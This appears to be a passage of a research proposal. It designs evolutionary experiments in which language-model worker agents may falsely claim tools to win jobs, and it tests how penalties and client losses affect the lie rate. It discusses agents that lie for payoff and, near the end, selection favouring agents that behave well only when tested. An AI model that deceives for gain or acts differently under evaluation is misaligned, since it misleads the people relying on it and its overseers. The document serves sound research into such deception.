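When clients evolve, most changes to the worker's payoffs don't affect the lie rate until they pass a threshold, while changes to the client's payoffs shift it gradually. *Stronger inspection incentives, less crime?* (Rauhut, 2015) calls this influence of one side's incentives on the other side's behavior the strategic incentive effect.

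The table measures the overlap of interests by shared payoffs rather than kinship because kinship also makes clients tolerate more liars. A client that hires a relative benefits from the relative's gain. With d = 1, clients at r = 0.2 would break even when 64% of weak workers lie, compared with 43% at r = 0. A little kinship could therefore increase lying in the hiring game before more kinship ended it. Sharing the client's gains and losses doesn't change the client's break-even point, so the prediction is simpler to test.

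If jobs vary in how much a bad hire would hurt, the lie rate should fall gradually instead of dropping at a single threshold. Human experiments on free messages have firmly established the direction of the effect. Minozzi and Woon, in *Numeric vs natural language messages in experimental cheap talk games*, report that people convey less information as their interests diverge, but still more than theory predicts, because senders tend to add a fixed amount to the truth.

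### Penalties in experiments with people

The least intuitive prediction in the table is that larger penalties won't reduce lying, and most of the human evidence is against it. In *Higher Punishment, Less Control?*, Rauhut (2009) applied the same reasoning to crime and predicted that heavier punishment would lead to fewer inspections but no less crime.

Rauhut and Junker (2009), in *Punishment Deters Crime Because Humans Are Bounded in Their Strategic Decision-Making*, tested this with 196 people in Leipzig. Half of them could steal from one another. Each of the others could pay to inspect one potential thief and earned a reward for catching a theft. Stealing brought in 5 points, and the fine was 6 points in one set of 15 rounds and 25 in another. Theory predicted that half of the potential thieves would steal under either fine, while the higher fine would reduce inspections from 83% to 20%.

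Theft and inspections both fell when the fine was larger. In typical rounds, 54–72% of potential thieves stole under the small fine and 33–52% under the large one. Inspections fell from 48–64% to 31–56%, much less than predicted. Rauhut and Junker concluded that punishment works because people are imperfect strategists. In their simulations, the average behavior of agents that responded exactly to their experience matched the theory over 1,000 rounds. When chance influenced each decision about as much as experience did, a larger fine reduced theft roughly as it had in the laboratory.

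Fifteen rounds may also have been too few for theft to recover after inspections fell, so the Leipzig results don't show whether the effect was lasting or temporary.

Checkers may also respond to penalties for reasons that the theory leaves out. In *Opening the Black Box* (Friehe, Hippel and Langenbach, 2026), an online experiment with 675 people, some participants chose how likely they were to catch someone who took money meant for charity. They chose a higher chance of detection for larger penalties when they or another person had set the penalty, but its size made no difference when a computer had drawn it at random. Potential takers didn't expect larger penalties to bring more detection in either case. The experiment doesn't test the equilibrium, because the game was played once and catching a taker protected the donation rather than the checker's own earnings. But it suggests that checkers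 may read a heavy penalty as a sign that the offense is serious.

Uncertainty can have the opposite effect. *The Impact of Fine Size and Uncertainty on Punishment and Deterrence* (Feess, Schramm and Wohlschlegel, 2014) found that people acting as judges punished suspects less often when fines were high and the evidence was poor, because they cared more about sparing the innocent than about catching the guilty. A language-model client that knew the size of the fine might show either reaction, so experimenters who want to test selection should not tell clients its size.

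### A design with twelve conditions

One design varies three settings together: c_W (0.2, 0.6 or 1.2), d (1 or 3), and whether clients evolve or are frozen. The other settings stay at x = 0.3, b = 1 and c_S = 0.

Each population has 1,000 workers and 1,000 clients, all running on the same model with different prompts. Before each job, the program gives a randomly chosen 30% of workers the tool the job requires. It deducts c_W from any worker that falsely claims to have the tool. As in the arithmetic market, no agent learns the payoffs. At each step, the program removes a random tenth of the workers and replaces them with copies of other workers, chosen in proportion to their average payoff plus 1. It does the same with clients, except in the frozen conditions, where a fixed program hires every claimant. Ten steps make one generation.

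The populations are large because chance easily destroys a mixture in a small one. At a lie rate of 0.14, twenty workers would include only about three liars. The program replaces a tenth at a time because replacing everyone at once would make each side change too much in response to the other, and the swings around the mixture would tend to grow.

| c_W | d | Lie rate, evolving clients | Share of claimants hired, evolving clients | Lie rate, frozen clients |
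|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.2 | 1 | 0.43 | 20% | 1 |
| 0.6 | 1 | 0.43 | 60% | 1 |
| 1.2 | 1 | Near 0 | Near 100% | 0 |
| 0.2 | 3 | 0.14 | 20% | 1 |
| 0.6 | 3 | 0.14 | 60% | 1 |
| 1.2 | 3 | Near 0 | Near 100% | 0 |

The four conditions with evolving clients and a c_W of 0.2 or 0.6 can distinguish the theory from the simple view that higher penalties always mean less lying. Both predict that lying will be rare when c_W is 1.2, so those conditions don't help. As c_W rises from 0.2 to 0.6, the theory predicts no change in lying and three times as much trust, whereas lying would halve if it fell in proportion to what a successful liar still gains, 1 − c_W. The theory also predicts that lying will fall by two-thirds when d rises from 1 to 3, although the liar's own payoffs don't change.

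*Communication Without the Cooperative Principle* (Rubin, Bruner and colleagues, 2015) showed that people can develop partly informative signals, so the four informative conditions should test how such signals change when the cost changes.

In the frozen conditions, a short experiment could easily support the simple view by mistake. If 2% of workers start with a lying rule, 96% would have one after 20 generations when c_W is 0.2, but only a little over half would when c_W is 0.6. The higher penalty slows the spread of lying but doesn't change how common it eventually becomes, so an experimenter who stopped at 20 generations would find a large effect of the penalty.

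Rewording complicates the comparison for much the same reason as the random decisions in Rauhut and Junker's simulations. Suppose that in each generation copying errors switch 2% of honest rules to lying and 2% of lying rules to honest, and likewise switch 2% of clients between hiring claimants and hiring no one. With d = 1, the predicted lie rates become 0.53, 0.41 and 0.11 as c_W rises, instead of 0.43, 0.43 and 0. Most of the difference between the first two arises because errors keep creating trusting clients where trust should be rare. If only 0.2% of the rules switch, the predictions are 0.44, 0.43 and 0.02. An experimenter should therefore reword few prompts, measure how often rewording changes a rule, and count a fall in lying as evidence against the theory only if it exceeds what those errors would produce.

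How much the experiment can reveal also depends on what the agents can say to each other. If workers can only claim or stay silent, the experimenter can measure how often workers with each new prompt claim when strong and when weak, and how often clients with each prompt hire after a claim and after silence. The program can then calculate all the payoffs. This makes large populations feasible, but it comes close to simulating the theory's own equations, and unexpected results can come only from how the prompts behave and how rewording changes them. Letting workers describe themselves in their own words and having clients read the descriptions is a harder test. Some workers might then win jobs through persuasiveness alone, which the theory leaves out. The four informative conditions are the ones most worth running with these written descriptions, which take more computation.

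### Raising every claim's cost or only the liar's

A separate test can distinguish the cost of honest claims from the cost of false ones. Clients evolve, d = 1, and every population starts with honest workers and trusting clients. The experimenter then applies one of five pairs of costs to each population.

| c_S | c_W | Strong workers who claim | Weak workers who claim | Whom clients hire |
|---|---|---|---|---|
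| 0 | 0 | No firm prediction | No firm prediction | No one |
| 1.2 | 1.2 | None | None | No one |
| 0 | 1.2 | All | None | Claimants |
| 0.5 | 1.2 | All | None | Claimants |
| −0.2 | 1.2 | All | None | Claimants |

Raising both costs from 0 to 1.2 ends lying, but it also ends honest claims. Raising only the liar's cost should end lying while all the strong workers still get jobs. The lie rate alone can't distinguish these two outcomes, so the experimenter should also report how many strong workers claim to be strong and how many get hired.

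Zahavi's original principle predicts honesty when strong workers pay 0.5 and dishonesty when they pay nothing or earn 0.2 by claiming. Számadó and colleagues' theory of trade-offs predicts honesty in all three cases. The results they report from the Budapest experiment are in line with their theory. The share of honest signals stayed between 57% and 60% whether high-quality players paid for the stronger signal, gave it for free or received money for it. The share was 49% when both signals cost the same, 56% when the stronger one cost everyone more, and 71% when the extra cost fell mainly on low-quality players. The conditions with c_S at 0 and −0.2 would add to these results, because the experiment never combined such costs with a high c_W.

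Their results also show why an experimenter should calculate mutual information within each population before averaging. The signals were arbitrary symbols, and when both had the same cost, high-quality players favored one symbol in half of the groups and the other symbol in the rest. Averaged over all groups, the symbols seemed unrelated to quality. Language-model agents could similarly adopt code words that mean opposite things in different populations.

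### Introducing rare strategies and fixing the share of liars

To test whether lying is evolutionarily stable, the experimenter introduces a few liars into an honest population and a few honest workers into a population of liars, because a high lie rate at the end of a run doesn't show stability. The Bidding Arena included neither test.

When clients hire every claimant, a liar among honest workers leaves 22% more copies than they do at c_W = 0.6 and 11% fewer at c_W = 1.2. A test of whether honest workers can invade a population of liars must first give clients time to adapt to the liars. If c_W is 0.6 and clients have stopped hiring, an honest worker leaves about 1.7 times as many copies as a liar, which keeps losing payoff on claims that win nothing. Each strategy can therefore invade the other, so neither is stable on its own and the population should end up with both. If clients are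 instead fixed to hire every claimant, only liars can invade at c_W = 0.6, so universal lying is stable.

Rare strategies often disappear by chance even when they have an advantage. A single liar's lineage would die out about four times in five, even with the 22% advantage. With twenty liars, all the lineages would die out about one time in fifty, so it is better to introduce a small group than a single liar.

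In a fixed-share test, the experimenter keeps the proportion of liars constant, replacing workers as needed, while clients keep evolving. With c_W = 0.6 and d = 1, when fewer than 43% of weak workers lie, clients evolve to hire claimants, so a weak worker that lies should earn about 0.4 per job. Above 43%, clients evolve to hire no one, and the liar loses 0.6. If d is 3, this switch should happen at 14%. If the measured payoff stayed the same at every share, that would mean clients were not limiting the lies.

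This test separates causation from correlation. In an ordinary run, a third factor, such as a bias in rewording, might reduce lying and trust at the same time. When the experimenter sets the share of liars directly, any change in the liars' payoff must come from how the other agents respond.

### Starting points, cycles and repetition

The same payoffs can lead to different results from different starting populations, as in Számadó's simulations of fighting animals. An experimenter should therefore start each condition from several mixtures, such as 5%, 50% and 95% liars, with both trusting and skeptical clients.

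In the twelve-condition design, the long-run averages should be the same from every starting mixture, because claiming costs strong workers nothing. The starting mixture can matter when true claims have a cost. Suppose c_W is 1.2, a tenth of strong workers claim, and a tenth of clients hire claimants. With c_S = 0, claims should spread until the population is honest. With c_S = 0.5, strong workers lose by claiming when fewer than half of clients hire claimants, so claims should die out. If claims spread anyway, the theory would be wrong about how signaling begins.

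In the four conditions where a mixture should evolve, small cycles last about 33 to 47 generations, and wider swings last longer. In a run of 300 generations, the experimenter can discard the first 100 and average the rest over at least four small cycles. The share of claimants that clients hire should be averaged over the same generations. *An Evolutionary Comparison of the Handicap Principle and Hybrid Equilibrium Theories* suggests looking for variation among receivers as well as senders, because a hybrid equilibrium should contain both trusting and unresponsive receivers. An honest population with a few random errors would need only one kind of receiver.

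An experiment should count each population, rather than each agent, as one observation. Agents in a population descend from one another, so a thousand liars may all be copies of a single accident. Pilgrim and colleagues counted populations in the arithmetic market and gave every condition the same ten sets of problems, but ten populations were too few to tell whether rewording alone had raised accuracy. Mitri and colleagues used 30 populations at each level of relatedness, which would be a better number for each of the four informative conditions.

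A small or noisy experiment will often find no significant difference even when there is one, so to test the prediction of no change, the experimenter should decide in advance how small a difference counts as none. With little rewording, a reasonable standard would be a difference in lie rates of less than 0.1 between c_W = 0.2 and c_W = 0.6, provided the experiment is large enough to rule out a bigger difference.

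Each condition also needs two comparison populations, one in which the agents that leave copies are chosen at random and one in which clients can't see the claims. In the arithmetic market without selection, the program removed two agents per round so that turnover at least matched that of the real markets. Otherwise, prompts in the comparison populations would have been reworded fewer times, and rewording alone could have caused some of the difference from the real markets.

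### Separating inherited lies from improvised ones

A population of language-model agents might lie more by the end of an experiment because the agents have worked out that lying benefits them, even if selection has had no effect.

When plants from two places differ, biologists grow both in the same soil to find out whether the difference is inherited. The experimenter can do the same with agents by saving the founders' prompts and testing them alongside their descendants' prompts in one neutral setting. All the agents get the same model, job description and tools, and none of them sees any results.

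If 10% of the founders and 70% of the descendants lie in the neutral setting, the descendants have inherited a stronger tendency to lie. If 10% of each group lie there but 70% of each group lie in the original market, the agents are responding to the market and selection has changed little. Intermediate results would mean that both selection and the market affect how often agents lie. The test should also compare descendants from different conditions. For example, with frozen clients, workers that evolved at c_W = 0.2 should still lie more in the neutral setting than those that evolved at 1.2.

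The experimenter also has to decide what descendants inherit. *Safety in Self-Evolving LLM Agent Systems* (2026) points out that self-evolving agents can pass acquired memories and tools directly to their descendants. A descendant might lie because its prompt tells it to or because it has inherited a note that a lie once worked. Testing the same prompt with and without the inherited memory would separate these two causes.

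The neutral setting should look like an ordinary job. *Safety in Self-Evolving LLM Agent Systems* warns that if evaluators remove agents that misbehave during tests, selection favors those that behave well only when tested. That danger is small if the test results never affect which agents are copied. But an evolved prompt may produce lies only in response to certain wording, such as a client's request for a guarantee, so the experimenter should repeat the test with several kinds of job.

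### If only three settings can be varied

An experiment should vary whether clients evolve, how much they lose from a bad hire, and the cost of a false claim. The twelve-condition design varies these three settings.

The first setting to vary is whether clients evolve, because it determines how the other two settings should affect lying. An experiment that uses only frozen clients, as the Bidding Arena did, cannot show how lying responds to distrust.

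The client's loss, d, is the second setting to vary. Of the two payoffs, only this one should reduce lying gradually as it rises, and a theory based only on the liar's incentives would predict no effect. Varying it also helps interpret the results for the liar's cost, c_W. If lying didn't change when c_W rose from 0.2 to 0.6, the agents might not be responding to selection at all. A large fall in lying when d tripled would rule that out.

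The cost of a false claim comes third and needs all three values. Comparing 0.2 with 0.6 tests whether lying stays the same below the threshold, and including 1.2 tests whether there is a threshold. Because d affects only clients, and frozen clients don't evolve, d = 1 and d = 3 are the same experiment when clients are frozen. The experimenter can therefore drop three of the twelve conditions if money is short.

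Overlap of interests might have a larger effect than any of these, but it is a lower priority because the robot experiments have already provided evidence that common interests make signals more reliable, and almost any theory of lying would predict that. The effort needed to check signals would be a better fourth choice. Its predicted effect is gradual, and the people who oversee AI agents can often make checking easier even when they can't change what the agents want.
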